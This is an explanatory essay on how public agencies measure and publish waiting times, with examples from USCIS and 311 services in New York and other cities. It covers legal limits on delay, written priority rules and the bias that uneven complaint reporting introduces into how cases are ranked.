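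An agency still has to decide when T starts and stops. According to the San Francisco Controller's Office's *Pothole response*, the clock starts when the public works department receives the request from 311, and staff record the request as complete once a crew has filled the potholes. The goal is 72 hours, but the monthly figure counts responses within three business days. A request that arrives at noon on a Friday reaches 72 hours at noon on Monday and three business days at noon on Wednesday. The difference could matter because the city has little margin. San Francisco Public Works reported that crews responded to 91 percent of requests in time in 2023, and Bidot's *Annual Performance Report* gives 90 percent for fiscal year 2024.

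The formula also doesn't show how long the slowest cases take. Two cities can both fill 90 percent of potholes within three days, while one fills the rest within a week and the other takes a year.

Houston's 311 manager chooses z from past performance, preferably using at least a full year of data to cover every season. Liu and Garg point out that an agency could, by definition, meet such targets with the resources it had. But the targets also preserve old decisions about where to send crews, whether or not those decisions were good. Politicians can instead set targets by weighing priorities, but they may then promise more than the crews can do. New York's parks department often misses its published targets for tree inspections, which no longer guide its work.

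For years, US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) aimed to decide applications for permanent residence, or "green cards", within 120 days, which was unachievable. *USCIS Has Unclear Website Information and Unrealistic Time Goals* (2018), a report by the inspector general of its parent department (DHS OIG), found that an application with an interview took at least 90 days even if nothing went wrong. A single request for more evidence gave the applicant another 87 to 98 days to reply, which put the case about 60 days over the target. By May 2017 the average was 282 days, according to the same report.

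A target also needs enough cases to be a fair test. Houston requires a review whenever a request type falls below 90 percent on time in a month. A department that gets 20 requests of one type each month and finishes 90 percent of them on time over the long run will fall below 90 percent in about one month in three by chance.

Pooling all request types avoids that problem but can hide the slow ones. The City of Dallas auditors who traced transfers between departments found that transportation and public works dealt with 91 percent of requests within the agreed time but missed its performance targets for four of six types. Similarly, a hypothetical department that finished 95 percent of 9,000 simple requests and 55 percent of 1,000 difficult ones on time would have an overall rate of 91 percent, which would be no use to anyone with a difficult request.

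### Counting the cases that are still open

Suppose a city receives 100 requests on one day. After 30 days it has closed 60 of them, 54 within the first 20 days. The share closed within 20 days is 54 percent. Dividing 54 by only the 60 closed cases would give 90 percent, because it leaves out the 40 open cases, which have all waited longer than 20 days.

San Francisco's transport agency calculates its punctuality in this misleading way. According to SFMTA's *Percentage of streets-related customer requests addressed within timeliness standards*, it divides the cases closed on time by all the cases closed. The 13-day average from India's complaint portal has the same weakness. San Francisco's public works department instead divides by all the requests it received in the month. That works because the city publishes the figure about a month later, after the three days allowed for each request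 have passed.

Leaving open cases out of the on-time rate also makes a department look worse when it catches up. A department that closes 90 cases on time and 10 late scores 90 percent. If it closes another 50 overdue cases in the same month, its score falls to 60 percent, although it has done more work and made nobody wait longer.

The simple division works only when every case in the group has had its full 20 days. To include its newest cases as well, an agency needs a survival estimate, the method medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of a study. Similarly, the agency knows how long an open case has lasted so far, but not how long it will last in total.

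Suppose the city closed 30 of its 100 requests in the first ten days, 24 in the next ten and six in the ten after that. Another 100 requests arrived ten days ago, and the city has closed 40 of them. The most common version of the method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, multiplies together the shares of open cases that stay open through each period.

| Period | Open at the start, and old enough to follow | Closed in the period | Share staying open | Share of all cases still open at the end |
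|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1–10 | 200 | 70 | 65% | 65% |
| Days 11–20 | 70 | 24 | 66% | 43% |
| Days 21–30 | 46 | 6 | 87% | 37% |

After day 10 the calculation leaves out the 60 newer cases that are still open, since nobody knows yet what will happen to them. By this calculation, 57 percent of cases close within 20 days, slightly more than the 54 percent from the older group alone, because the newer cases have moved faster so far.

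The method assumes that newer cases will behave like older ones, so its forecasts will be misleading if the city has just lost half its crews or staff have started taking the easy cases first. It also depends on accurate closure records. If an agency counts cases closed at a deadline without work as repairs, its forecast will be too optimistic. If it treats them as still open, it assumes that they would eventually have been repaired. It is safer to report the shares of cases repaired, closed without work and still open at each date.

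The city can use the same data to give a better answer to someone who has already waited. Of the 46 older requests that were still open after 20 days, the city closed only six in the next ten days. A resident who asks on day 20 therefore has about a 13 percent chance of seeing the case closed by day 30.

### When other cases go first

A forecast for one case also has to account for the queue ahead of it. If a department has 1,200 cases ahead of a resident's and finishes 40 a week, the resident can expect to wait 30 weeks. But if new urgent cases take ten of those 40 places each week, the department finishes only 30 of the queued cases a week, and the wait becomes 40 weeks.

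| New urgent cases per week | Places left for the queue | Wait for 1,200 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 30 weeks |
| 5 | 35 | 34 weeks |
| 10 | 30 | 40 weeks |
| 20 | 20 | 60 weeks |
| 30 | 10 | 120 weeks |

Each extra urgent case adds more delay than the one before, because fewer places are left for other cases. A department that averages 10 urgent cases a week, but sometimes has 20 a week for months, can honestly give a range of 34 to 60 weeks but not a single date. It can explain that the range is wide mainly because the number of urgent cases varies.

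Some cases ahead will drop out because the person withdraws the request or staff merge it with another. If 10 percent of the 1,200 drop out, the estimated wait falls from 40 weeks to 36. The agency also has to count only the cases waiting for the same crew or the same kind of officer.

Agencies can test a forecasting method before publishing any dates. They take the cases that were pending on a chosen day last year, forecast when each would finish using only the records available on that day, and count how many finished within the forecast range. If the ranges were meant to cover 80 percent of cases but covered only 60 percent, they were too narrow.

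### How USCIS calculates its processing times

USCIS has published processing times for many years and has changed the method more than once.

| Period | Published figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before March 2018 | A date worked out from the number of pending applications | Jumped when the agency moved cases between offices |
| 2018 pilot, for four common forms | A range from the time taken by 50 percent of the previous month's completed cases to the time taken by 93 percent | Very wide, and based on completed cases only |
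| After a redesign in 2022 | The time within which it completed 80 percent of the cases decided in the past six months | No typical wait, and still based on completed cases only |

USCIS's old method used "cycle time", the number of pending cases divided by the number the agency completed that month, according to the American Immigration Council's *How USCIS Estimates Application and Petition Processing Times*. With 3,000 pending cases and 500 completions a month, the cycle time is six months. USCIS published the result as a calendar date, which website visitors could easily mistake for the filing date of the cases officers were then working on, though the two dates were unrelated.

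The USCIS office in Reno, Nevada, worked quickly, so the agency sent it applications from other offices. Its pending cases rose, and in the 2016 fiscal year the website gave a processing time of 518 days, when the actual average was 184 days. DHS OIG treated the 518 days as simply misleading, but 184 days was probably too optimistic for someone who joined the longer queue, because an average of completed cases leaves out everyone still waiting. That applicant needed the number of cases ahead and a realistic rate of work.

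The pilot's ranges were more accurate but hard to use. In July 2018 a family-based green card application in Albuquerque took between 10.5 and 23.5 months. For most other forms, USCIS set the upper end 30 percent above the cycle time without explaining why.

In its *Recommendations to USCIS on Publicly Posted Processing Times for Benefits Requests* (2023), the American Immigration Lawyers Association objected to the newer figure, the time within which USCIS completed 80 percent of cases. The Nebraska office's figure for employment-based green cards was 27.5 months, and applicants could not tell whether most people had waited 26 months or ten. The association asked USCIS to publish the times within which it completed 25, 50 and 75 percent of cases. It also asked for an estimate that multiplied the number of cases ahead by the average time to complete one. This calculation works only if "time"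 means the gap between one completion and the next. If each case takes ten months but the office finishes 500 a month, it clears a queue of 1,000 in two months.

Figures based on completed cases also lag behind current waits. The published time for O-1 visas, for people with extraordinary ability, rose from 7.5 months in December 2025 to 10.5 months in March 2026, according to Manifest Law. Axios' *Entrapment* (2026) reports that citizenship applications took about five months in June 2024 and about ten in June 2026. Anyone relying on a published time while waits are growing will usually expect a decision too early. The median, the time within which half of cases are complete, is easier to understand but has the same flaw. It rose from 3.8 to 11.6 months for relatives' petitions between the 2015 and 2020 fiscal years, according to *U.S. Citizenship And Immigration Services*, a report by Congress's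 audit office, GAO. USCIS was also setting aside many of these petitions until a visa became available, and a petition on hold doesn't count toward the median until it is decided.

Frozen cases have the same effect on a larger scale. Members of Congress (2026) wrote in May that nearly 12 million applications were awaiting a decision and that USCIS had stopped processing applications from nationals of 40 countries. The published times cover only completed cases, so they leave out the frozen ones. In an invented example, an office completes 100 cases in at most ten months each, then decides 30 frozen cases that have each waited 24 months. The 80 percent mark among these 130 cases is the 104th fastest, so the published time jumps from ten months or less to 24 just as the oldest cases get an answer.

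### Who may ask about a late case

The processing time that USCIS publishes is the time within which it completed 80 percent of cases, but an applicant can generally send an enquiry only after waiting longer than 93 percent of completed cases took. According to Upadhye's *USCIS Processing Times Explained 2026*, USCIS also won't treat a case as late if, in the past 60 days, the agency has sent a notice, updated the online status or received evidence it asked for. Upadhye adds that applicants should wait at least six months before enquiring about forms without a published time.

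The enquiry date can also move. If USCIS updates its data and the 93 percent mark rises, someone a week away from being allowed to ask may have to wait another two months. For some applicants, the date came too early after a record number of green card applications arrived in October and November 2020. The published times still reflected earlier cases, so within months some of the new applications appeared to be late. According to AILA, applicants then sent many pointless enquiries, which made extra work for the agency.

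USCIS sets the threshold at 93 percent so that staff can decide cases instead of answering letters. This aim is reasonable, since an enquiry does not move a case forward in the queue. But enquiries sometimes uncover a misplaced file or a stalled background check, and applicants with these problems lose most by waiting. It would take less work to have the agency's software list cases with no recorded activity for several months, so that staff could look for lost files without waiting for a complaint.

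Even a permitted enquiry may not help. In an August letter, Members of Congress (2026) listed replies that their staff had received from USCIS about constituents' cases. According to one reply, USCIS finished producing a work permit on 27 July and the post office had already delivered it on 30 June. Others repeated the same generic paragraphs whatever the question. The replies came from a no-reply address, so staff who wanted a correction had to start again and often wait weeks.

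Until USCIS opens an application, the applicant has no proof of having applied and no receipt number, so they can't ask about the case or check its status. USCIS had a "frontlog" of 38,500 unopened applications at the end of March 2026, according to Axios, and the May letter from Congress cites an earlier report of more than 240,000.

### When a delay becomes unlawful

A published processing time is not a legal limit. Legal limits range from a fixed number of days to a general duty not to take too long.

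Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone the right to have their affairs handled "within a reasonable time" by EU institutions and agencies. It doesn't directly bind a city or a national benefits office, although national authorities must follow similar principles of good administration when they apply EU law. A reasonable time has no fixed length. Courts look at how much is at stake for the person, how complicated the case is and how both sides have behaved. Some EU laws set a deadline. Under the Visa Code, for example, consulates normally have 15 days to decide on a short-stay visa and can extend this to 45.

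In the Netherlands, the General Administrative Law Act sets eight weeks as the longest reasonable time for deciding an application when no other law sets a period. The agency can extend this by writing within those weeks to name a later date. An applicant who gets no decision in time can send a notice of default. If two more weeks pass without a decision, the agency generally owes a daily penalty for up to 42 days, and the applicant can ask a court to order a decision. The limit applies to requests for a formal decision, such as a permit or a benefit, so it usually doesn't cover a request to repair a broken bin.

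US federal law requires agencies to finish matters "within a reasonable time" and lets courts compel action that an agency has "unreasonably delayed". To decide what is unreasonable, courts use six considerations from a 1984 appeals court ruling, *Telecommunications Research & Action Center v. FCC*, known as TRAC:

- The agency's timing must follow a "rule of reason".
- A timetable or other sign from Congress of the speed it expects can help to define that rule.
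- Courts tolerate delay less when health and welfare are at stake than in economic regulation.
- Courts consider what speeding up one matter would do to others of equal or higher priority.
- They consider who is harmed by the delay and how badly.
- They don't need to find bad faith to call a delay unreasonable.

People who sue over a slow queue often lose on the fourth consideration. The same appeals court held in 1991, in a case about generic drug approvals, that moving one applicant to the front would only move everyone else back. An agency that can show it works through cases in a consistent order therefore has a strong defense even when it is slow, but its defense is weaker if it lets cases overtake each other without a stated reason.

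Congress has said that immigration applications should take no more than 180 days, but it worded this as a wish, so courts treat it as a guide at most. It did set a firm limit for one step, letting citizenship applicants go to federal court if USCIS has not decided their application within 120 days of the interview. In *Yavari v. Pompeo* (2019), a California federal court observed that, in cases without such a limit, judges often accepted immigration delays of three to five years and generally found longer ones unreasonable. More than 5.6 million people have waited over six months for USCIS, according to Axios, and most of them would have little chance in court under that approach.

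Refusing to process a group of cases is different from processing them slowly. A person in a frozen group doesn't need to prove that the queue moves too slowly, because the agency isn't processing their case at all. In June 2026 a federal judge ruled that the government had illegally paused immigration benefits for people from 39 countries (ABC News, *Judge says Trump admin illegally paused immigration benefits due to 'anti-immigrant animus'*, 2026). The government asked for the ruling to be put on hold while it appealed, and Judge John McConnell refused in July (Ramirez, *Judge Blocks Trump's Attempt to Halt USCIS Immigration Processing*, 2026).

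### What estimates do to people who wait

Most experiments on waiting concern minutes on the phone or at a screen, not months without a decision. Munichor and Rafaeli (2007), in *Numbers or Apologies?*, compared how 123 callers responded to hearing music, apologies or their place in the queue. Those who heard their place were the least likely to hang up and rated the call most highly. A second study, with 83 people in a simulated phone queue, suggested that the difference came from a sense of making progress rather than from how long the wait felt.

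The best kind of information may depend on the length of the wait. Hui and Tse (1996), in *What to Tell Consumers in Waits of Different Lengths*, told people either the expected duration or their place in the queue. Neither made much difference in short waits. The expected duration helped more in medium waits, and the place in the queue helped more in long ones. But even the long waits in the study lasted only minutes, and in a public service urgent cases can push people back in the queue, which would make them feel they were losing progress.

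Missing a promised time does harm. *The Impact of Waiting Time Guarantees on Customers' Waiting Experiences* (Kumar, Kalwani and Dada, 1997) reports laboratory experiments in which people guaranteed a maximum wait were more satisfied at the end if the service kept the guarantee. If the service broke it, they were less satisfied than people who had no guarantee. This fits the frustration of the Atlanta community leader who was given a due date and then heard nothing.

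This is an argument for agencies to give later dates that they can keep. But a date that is far too late leads people to turn down jobs, postpone travel or pay for a private repair, and a satisfaction survey won't pick up this harm. Dates that are too early can also do harm. Renewals under DACA, the programme that protects some people who came to the US as children from deportation, took a median of seven months in October 2026, and some people lost their jobs while they waited, according to CBS News' *DACA renewal applications face record delays, costing some their jobs*. Someone who expected a quick renewal had no reason to apply early.

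### Publishing the date

An agency should publish a typical processing time and a late one, such as the times within which it finishes 50 percent and 90 percent of cases, and it should include open cases when calculating both. The gap between the two shows how uncertain the date is. The quartiles that immigration lawyers proposed would also show the spread, but a quarter of applicants would still wait longer than the highest figure, so quartiles are less useful to someone who has to plan for a long wait.

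Each kind of case needs its own figures, and so does each office if offices work at different speeds. Cases on hold, such as those waiting for evidence or for a visa to become available, should appear separately with the reason for the hold. If the categories are too narrow, each will have too few cases for a reliable figure. A city that gets four reports a year of one type of fault should pool them with reports of similar faults and tell residents that it has done so.

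Monthly forecast updates are enough for most queues, with an extra one after a storm, a surge in applications or a loss of staff. The case page should keep the earlier forecast next to the new one and explain the change, since an unexplained change looks like a mistake. But once the agency has told someone the date from which they may complain, that date should never move later.

Finally, the agency has to decide in advance what will happen when it misses a date. In Houston, a resident whose request is overdue can call 311 and have it escalated for priority handling. The city also emails an explanation at the start for any type of request with a target of more than 30 days. Escalating a case when a resident calls pushes back the cases of people who don't call. Automatic alerts to a supervisor are fairer because they cover every overdue case, whether or not the resident complains. The supervisor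 would then have to record what is holding up the case and send the resident a new date.

For the resident with 1,200 cases ahead, the first message could read: "We expect to repair your pavement in 34 to 60 weeks, most likely in about 40. Urgent repairs go first, and a wet winter could push yours towards week 60. If we haven't finished by then, a supervisor will write to you within five working days with the reason and a new date."

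## Writing down the priority rule and checking that it is followed

A message that urgent repairs go first helps a resident only if the agency has decided what counts as urgent, how much staff time urgent cases can take and what happens to everyone else. Agencies often decide only the first and leave the rest to habit. *Scaling the Queue* (Aldridge, Donat and colleagues, 2026) describes how New York's Department of Buildings orders complaints mainly by a severity code and then by date of arrival. Two complaints with the same code and date could still wait very different times, because areas can have different numbers of inspectors.

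### What a complete rule contains

The rule below is an invented example for a parks department that can inspect ten trees a day and receives four urgent and four routine reports a day.

| Part of the rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Classes | Urgent: hanging branches and leaning trees. Routine: pruning, and roots that lift the pavement |
| Criteria and weights | A "yes" to "Could it fall on someone?" makes a report urgent. A day's delay to an urgent report counts as much as nine days' delay to a routine one |
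| Division of staff | Urgent reports get at least 55 percent of inspections and routine ones 45 percent. Each area gets inspectors according to its number of trees and their condition |
| Order within a class | Oldest first, but an inspector may take other reports from the same street on one trip |
| Effect of waiting | A routine report that has waited 60 days becomes urgent |
| Overrides | A district supervisor may move a case and must record why |
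| Cases never handled | Trees on private land |

Agencies are probably most reluctant to write the last row. According to Liu and Garg, New York's parks department (NYC Parks) received 75,076 requests for tree inspections in 2019 and completed 48,340 inspections, so more than a third of requests went without one. NYC Parks has since made one exclusion explicit. It says it no longer accepts requests for new street trees and instead plants neighbourhood by neighbourhood over nine years, starting with those most vulnerable to heat. Someone who wants a tree outside their house may dislike that answer, but they won't be left waiting for a reply.

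The order in which cases within a priority class are handled can conflict with a service target. St. Louis aims to remove hazardous trees within 30 days. It missed that goal in the second quarter of 2026 because crews were clearing requests that were already older than 30 days, according to the City of St. Louis' *Forestry Division Data*. Suppose a city gets 30 requests a month, can handle 30 and has a backlog of 60. If crews take the oldest first, everyone waits about two months and the city never meets a 30-day target. If they take the newest first, every new request is handled on time and the policy looks perfect in the statistics, but the 60 old requests wait forever. Liu and Garg point out that an agency interested only in short delays would do best to discard its oldest cases.

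Raising a case's priority as it waits protects those 60 people, but it works only if few cases reach the limit. If routine reports in the invented department rose to eight a day and inspectors could handle only six, the backlog would grow by two a day. After about six months, every new routine report would face a 60-day wait and eventually become urgent, so the distinction between the two classes would mean very little.

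Overrides also need a written limit. A supervisor may have a good reason to move a case up the queue, for example if a broken pavement keeps a wheelchair user from leaving home. Without a recorded reason, nobody can later tell that decision from a favour to a council member.

An agency that inspects first and repairs later needs a priority rule for each stage, because it knows much more after the inspection. New York's inspectors rate the risk from each tree, and crews then have seven days for "immediate" work and 28 for "high-priority" work. NYC Parks met these limits 96 and 99 percent of the time in the 2025 fiscal year, but the figures cover only trees already rated. Only 12 percent of reports about roots damaging pavements or sewers got a first response within the promised 30 days.

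### Three ways to share out the work

First come, first served is the easiest method to explain and check, but a hanging branch waits behind every older pruning request. Under strict priority, inspectors take a routine case only when no urgent case is waiting. Guaranteed shares give each class a minimum part of the work while it has cases waiting, and any unused part goes to the other class. The differences matter most when reports increase. The table uses the same department, with ten inspections a day.

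| Method | Routine reports rise from 4 to 8 a day | Urgent reports rise from 4 to 10 a day |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | Waits grow for everyone | Waits grow for everyone |
| Strict priority | Urgent cases stay on time; the routine backlog grows by 2 a day | Inspectors never reach a routine case |
| Guaranteed shares (55 and 45 percent) | Urgent cases stay on time; the routine backlog grows by 2 a day | Routine cases stay on time; the urgent backlog grows by 4 a day |

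Strict priority can leave low-priority cases waiting forever. Guaranteeing each priority class a share of inspectors' time prevents this, but inspectors may then be looking at overgrown hedges while dangerous branches pile up. The rule therefore needs an exception for emergencies, and it should state who declares an emergency and when it ends. After a tropical storm in August 2020, tree reports in New York reached about ten times their usual number, and the city brought in staff from other agencies.

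### How Liu and Garg's model sets targets

Liu and Garg studied what targets New York's parks department could promise for tree inspections and how it should divide its inspectors to meet them. In their model, the city chooses how many inspections each borough can carry out in a day and what share of those each category of report is guaranteed. Reports arrive at random around a steady average rate, and inspectors take the oldest report in each category first.

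Call a borough's daily capacity C, a category's guaranteed share φ, and the number of its reports that inspectors have to deal with each day s. The category is sure of φC inspections a day, so its margin is φC − s. If the margin is above zero, the chance that an inspection takes longer than z days has an upper limit:

Pr(T > z) ≤ e^(−(φC − s)z)

The invented department guarantees 5.5 inspections a day for urgent reports and receives four such reports a day, which leaves a margin of 1.5. At most 22 percent of urgent reports are still waiting after one day (e^−1.5), and at most 10 percent after about 1.5 days. The department can therefore promise an inspection within about 1.5 days and expect to keep that promise at least 90 percent of the time. For any category, the number of days it can promise with 90 percent reliability is 2.3 divided by the margin, because e^−2.3 is about 0.1.

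The next step is to measure how good a set of targets is. The cost of a report is

r × (πz + D(1 − π))

where r is the risk weight, π is the share of such reports that inspectors ever reach, and D is a penalty, in days, for those they never reach. The efficiency measure adds up the cost of all reports in the city. The equity measure takes each category in turn, subtracts the cost per report in the best-served borough from the cost in the worst-served one, and adds up these gaps. Lower is better for both.

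Liu and Garg apply these measures to real records, using the median wait for z and setting D at 100 days. Hazard reports, such as a hanging branch, have a risk weight of 10. Their figures for 2019 give the following costs.

| Borough | Median wait for a hazard inspection | Hazard reports inspected | Cost per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bronx | 2 days | 82% | 196 |
| Brooklyn | 4 days | 86% | 174 |
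| Manhattan | 1 day | 73% | 277 |
| Queens | 1.5 days | 84% | 173 |
| Staten Island | 1 day | 70% | 307 |

Manhattan and Staten Island had the shortest waits and the highest costs, because inspectors there never reached more than a quarter of the reports. An agency that publishes only the waits of the people it served would rank the boroughs in nearly the reverse order.

### Why the efficient targets follow a square root

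Suppose inspectors eventually reach every report, so only the waits matter. The hypothetical department can carry out ten inspections a day and receives eight reports, which leaves two spare inspections a day to divide between the classes. The total risk-weighted wait is the sum of daily reports × risk weight × target wait for each class.

| Division of the two spare inspections | Urgent target | Routine target | Total cost |
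|---|---|---|---|
| Equal: 1 and 1 | 2.3 days | 2.3 days | 92 |
| By square root: 1.5 and 0.5 | 1.5 days | 4.6 days | 74 |
| By risk weight: 1.8 and 0.2 | 1.3 days | 11.5 days | 92 |

An urgent report matters nine times as much as a routine one, but giving urgent reports nine times the spare capacity is no better than an equal split, because extra capacity has diminishing returns. Raising a class's spare capacity from 0.5 to 1 inspection a day halves its target, while raising it from 1 to 1.5 shortens the target by only a third.

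The best way to divide spare capacity is in proportion to the square root of each class's volume times its risk weight. Here that is √(4 × 9) = 6 for urgent reports and √(4 × 1) = 2 for routine ones, so urgent reports get three quarters of the spare capacity. This guarantees 5.5 inspections a day for urgent reports and 4.5 for routine ones, hence the 55 and 45 percent in the invented rule. Each class's target is inversely proportional to its square root, so a class with four times the volume times weight of another has a target half as long.

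The targets are sensitive to the workload. If reports rose from eight to nine a day in the same proportions, only one spare inspection would remain, and both targets would double.

The targets are cautious. Under the model's assumptions, plain first come, first served would finish 90 percent of all the invented department's reports within about 1.2 days, sooner than either target. The formula counts only the inspections guaranteed to a class and ignores those it can borrow when the other queue is empty. An agency can therefore promise the resulting dates even if the other class surges, but it should not use them as forecasts.

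Equity becomes a concern when the city has several boroughs. If they all had the same mix of reports, the most efficient targets would also be the most equal. Efficiency and equity conflict more when the boroughs differ more and when there is less spare capacity.

### What the study found in New York

Real reports arrive in bursts and outnumber the inspections, so Liu and Garg also built a simulation. It replays each day's reports from 2019 with the number of inspections the city carried out that day, changing only how the department divides those inspections among boroughs and categories. Inspectors can drop some requests, as they do in practice. A search program tried thousands of policies, and the researchers tested the best ones on reports from 2021 and 2022, leaving out 2020 because of the storm. The table's figures are scaled so that actual practice equals 100.

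| Year | Measure | Most efficient policy | Most equitable policy | Balanced policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Total cost | 80.0 | 90.2 | 80.8 |
| 2019 | Gap between boroughs | 82.5 | 42.6 | 44.7 |
| 2021 | Total cost | 75.8 | 68.6 | 73.7 |
| 2021 | Gap between boroughs | 66.4 | 45.7 | 52.1 |
| 2022 | Total cost | 66.0 | 71.8 | 66.5 |
| 2022 | Gap between boroughs | 62.1 | 53.2 | 49.5 |

Every policy did better than actual practice on both measures in all three years, with no extra inspections. In 2019 the most equitable policy cost 12.8 percent more than the most efficient one and cut the gap between boroughs by a further 48.3 percent. The balanced policy achieved nearly all of the gain on each measure. Moving inspectors freely around the city improved efficiency by only about 5 percent more. The ranking of the policies is less reliable than their advantage over actual practice, because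 the "most equitable" policy was also the most efficient in 2021.

The efficiency gain depends on the risk weights. Inspectors' average risk ratings hardly differ between categories, ranging by borough from 6.8 to 7.4 for hazards and from 5.4 to 7.2 for pruning requests. Liu and Garg therefore talked to the department's staff and assigned weights from 10 for hazards down to 4 for pruning. With equal weights, their policies were about 2 percent less efficient than actual practice, though the gaps between boroughs still shrank considerably. Choosing the weights is a policy decision, so they belong in the written rule.

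The gains also come partly from leaving low-priority requests uninspected. The most efficient policy would inspect at least 95 percent of hazard reports in every borough but only 5 percent of pruning requests in Queens, compared with the 24 percent that inspectors actually reached there. An agency that adopted it would have to list most pruning requests among the cases it never handles. According to the researchers, the department instead sets aside periods with extra staff to clear low-priority cases.

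The equity measure adds up the gaps in all categories, so a policy can score well even if one gap gets much wider. The policy that scores best on equity would inspect practically every report of root damage in Brooklyn and Manhattan but only 11 percent in Queens, down from 64 percent in practice. By the study's formula, this more than doubles the gap for root damage. A city should check each category separately before calling such a policy fair.

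The parks department has not adopted any of this. It was still redesigning its targets when Liu and Garg last described the project.

### When the published order is the wrong way round

New York's inspectors generally responded to hazards sooner than to illegal tree damage, although the city's published targets imply the opposite order, allowing 14 days for a hazard and eight for illegal damage. In 2019 the median wait was between one and four days for a hazard, depending on the borough, and between four and 26 for illegal damage. The inspectors' order makes more sense than the published one, but residents had no way of knowing about it.

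In NYC Parks figures for the 2025 fiscal year, the share of targets the city meets also shows which reports it handles first.

| Report | Time to first action | Goal | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallen branch or limb | 8 days | 95% | 83% |
| Dead or dying tree | 7 days, or 30 for recently planted trees | 90% | 75% |
| Branches hitting a building | 30 days | 95% | 28% |
| Roots damaging a pavement or sewer | 30 days | 85% | 12% |

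New York City allows more time for a branch hitting a building than for a fallen branch, and aims to meet both deadlines 95 percent of the time. It met the deadline for branches hitting a building only 28 percent of the time, down from 73 percent a year earlier. The New York City Comptroller's *New York City's Living Infrastructure* attributes the strain on tree care to storms, staff shortages and limited funding, with 274 forestry, horticulture and park enforcement positions paid for by one-year contracts. New Yorkers for Parks' *Testimony to NYC Council on Trees* reports more than 30,000 unresolved tree-care requests. A better rule can't make up for missing staff, but it can show residents whose reports will wait.

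### When the number of complaints sets priority

Some agencies also consider how many people complain. New York's parks department gives priority to problems with more reports, according to *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022), whose co-author Bhandaram worked for the department. This makes some sense, since a tree may get many reports because many people walk under it, and residents report dangerous problems faster. In the study, they reported hazards at about 3.3 times the rate of illegal tree damage.

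The number of complaints about a pothole depends partly on who lives nearby. Suppose a pothole needs five complaints to count, as one Atlanta resident guessed. Two areas have identical potholes, but each pothole draws three reports on average in the first area and one in the second. If people report independently of each other, the chance that a pothole gets exactly k reports when the average is m is m^k × e^−m ÷ k! (the Poisson distribution). The chance of four or fewer reports is then 81.5 percent in the first area and 99.6 percent in the second, so about 18 percent of potholes in the first area and 0.4 percent in the second reach the threshold.

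| Reports needed | Area with 3 reports on average | Area with 1 report on average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 63% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 80% | 26% | 3 |
| 3 | 58% | 8% | 7 |
| 5 | 18% | 0.4% | 50 |

Although the roads are equally bad, a threefold difference in reporting becomes a fiftyfold difference in priority. A lower threshold is fairer, but even with a threshold of one report, the city never hears about 37 percent of the potholes in the second area.

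An agency can avoid most of this by measuring what the complaints are supposed to indicate. If a pothole matters more on a busy road, the rule can use traffic counts. Extra reports then help confirm the location or show that the problem has got worse, but their number doesn't determine priority.

### How researchers measure unequal reporting

An area that sends few reports may have few problems or few people who report them, and the number of reports alone doesn't show which. Liu and colleagues use duplicate reports to tell the two apart. Once a first report shows that a problem exists, they count how many more arrive before an inspector or crew deals with it, for at most 100 days.

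Suppose residents of two areas each report 100 fallen trees, and each tree stays on the city's list for ten days after the first report. Each area then has 1,000 tree-days during which people could send another report. If residents of the first area send 150 more reports, the rate is 0.15 reports per tree per day, and a newly fallen tree there would go unreported for about 1 ÷ 0.15, or seven, days. If residents of the second area send 50 more, the delay is 20 days. These delays can be estimated without knowing how many trees fell.

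The researchers applied this to reports about New York's street trees from mid-2017 to mid-2020, after removing repeat reports from the same person. They accounted for the type of problem, the tree's condition and size, and the inspector's risk rating. These are the estimated average delays before the first report, for a tree of average size.

| Problem | Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
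| Illegal tree damage | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Root damage to a pavement or sewer | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

The reporting rate differed by up to three times between smaller areas. Rates were higher in areas with denser populations, higher incomes, and larger shares of residents who had degrees or were white. Each of these links was modest, and the study doesn't establish causes. Reporting also varied widely between areas in Chicago, where there were more than 900,000 reports, but some of the links with residents' characteristics were different.

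The method assumes that people report independently and that the second report arrives at the same rate as the first. These assumptions may fail if neighbours talk to each other, or if someone sees warning tape around a tree and assumes the city knows. The method also doesn't suit private problems such as bedbugs in a flat.

*Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) avoids those assumptions by using inspections the city carries out whether or not anyone complains. New York, for example, rates the condition of every street about once a year and checks some areas for rats block by block. The researchers combined about one million inspections of five kinds with 9.6 million reports to 311 from 2021 to 2023. They left out inspections that followed a complaint, since those would have reintroduced the bias.

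They then trained a model on 18 months of data and compared its predictions with inspection results from the next six months. The correlation between predicted and actual conditions was 0.10 with reports alone and 0.53 with reports and inspections together, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Most of the improvement came from the inspections, because adding reports helped mainly when inspections were scarce and the reports were informative, as with rats. Among areas with the same level of actual problems, those with higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents sent more reports.

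Both studies cover New York and share an author, but they measure reporting in quite different ways, so their agreement is good evidence that complaints there are a biased guide to need.

### Adjusting the rule for people who report late

Unequal reporting can influence a priority rule even if complaints are not one of its criteria. In 2019, New York's boroughs got inspectors in close proportion to the requests they sent. Queens, for example, sent 40 percent of the requests and got 39.6 percent of the inspections. If residents of one area report less than others with the same problems, that area gets fewer inspectors.

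Liu and colleagues estimate that the most dangerous tree problems took about two days from occurrence to repair in Manhattan and 14 in Queens, including the time before anyone reported them. Slow reporting was not the only cause of delay, since people in the Bronx reported such problems quickly but the city was slow to resolve them.

They suggest three remedies: sending more staff to areas that report late, inspecting those areas without waiting for complaints, and ordering cases by the estimated date of the problem instead of the date of the report. For example, a hazard reported in Manhattan on Monday probably arose on Saturday, and one reported in Queens on Tuesday probably arose on Friday, so the Queens case would go first. This ordering is fairer on average, but it can be wrong in an individual case. The Queens resident may have called within an hour of the hazard arising, and the Manhattan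 resident would still see the later report handled first. An agency that orders cases this way has to say so in its written rule. Planting trees by neighbourhood, as New York now does, avoids the problem because residents don't have to request them.

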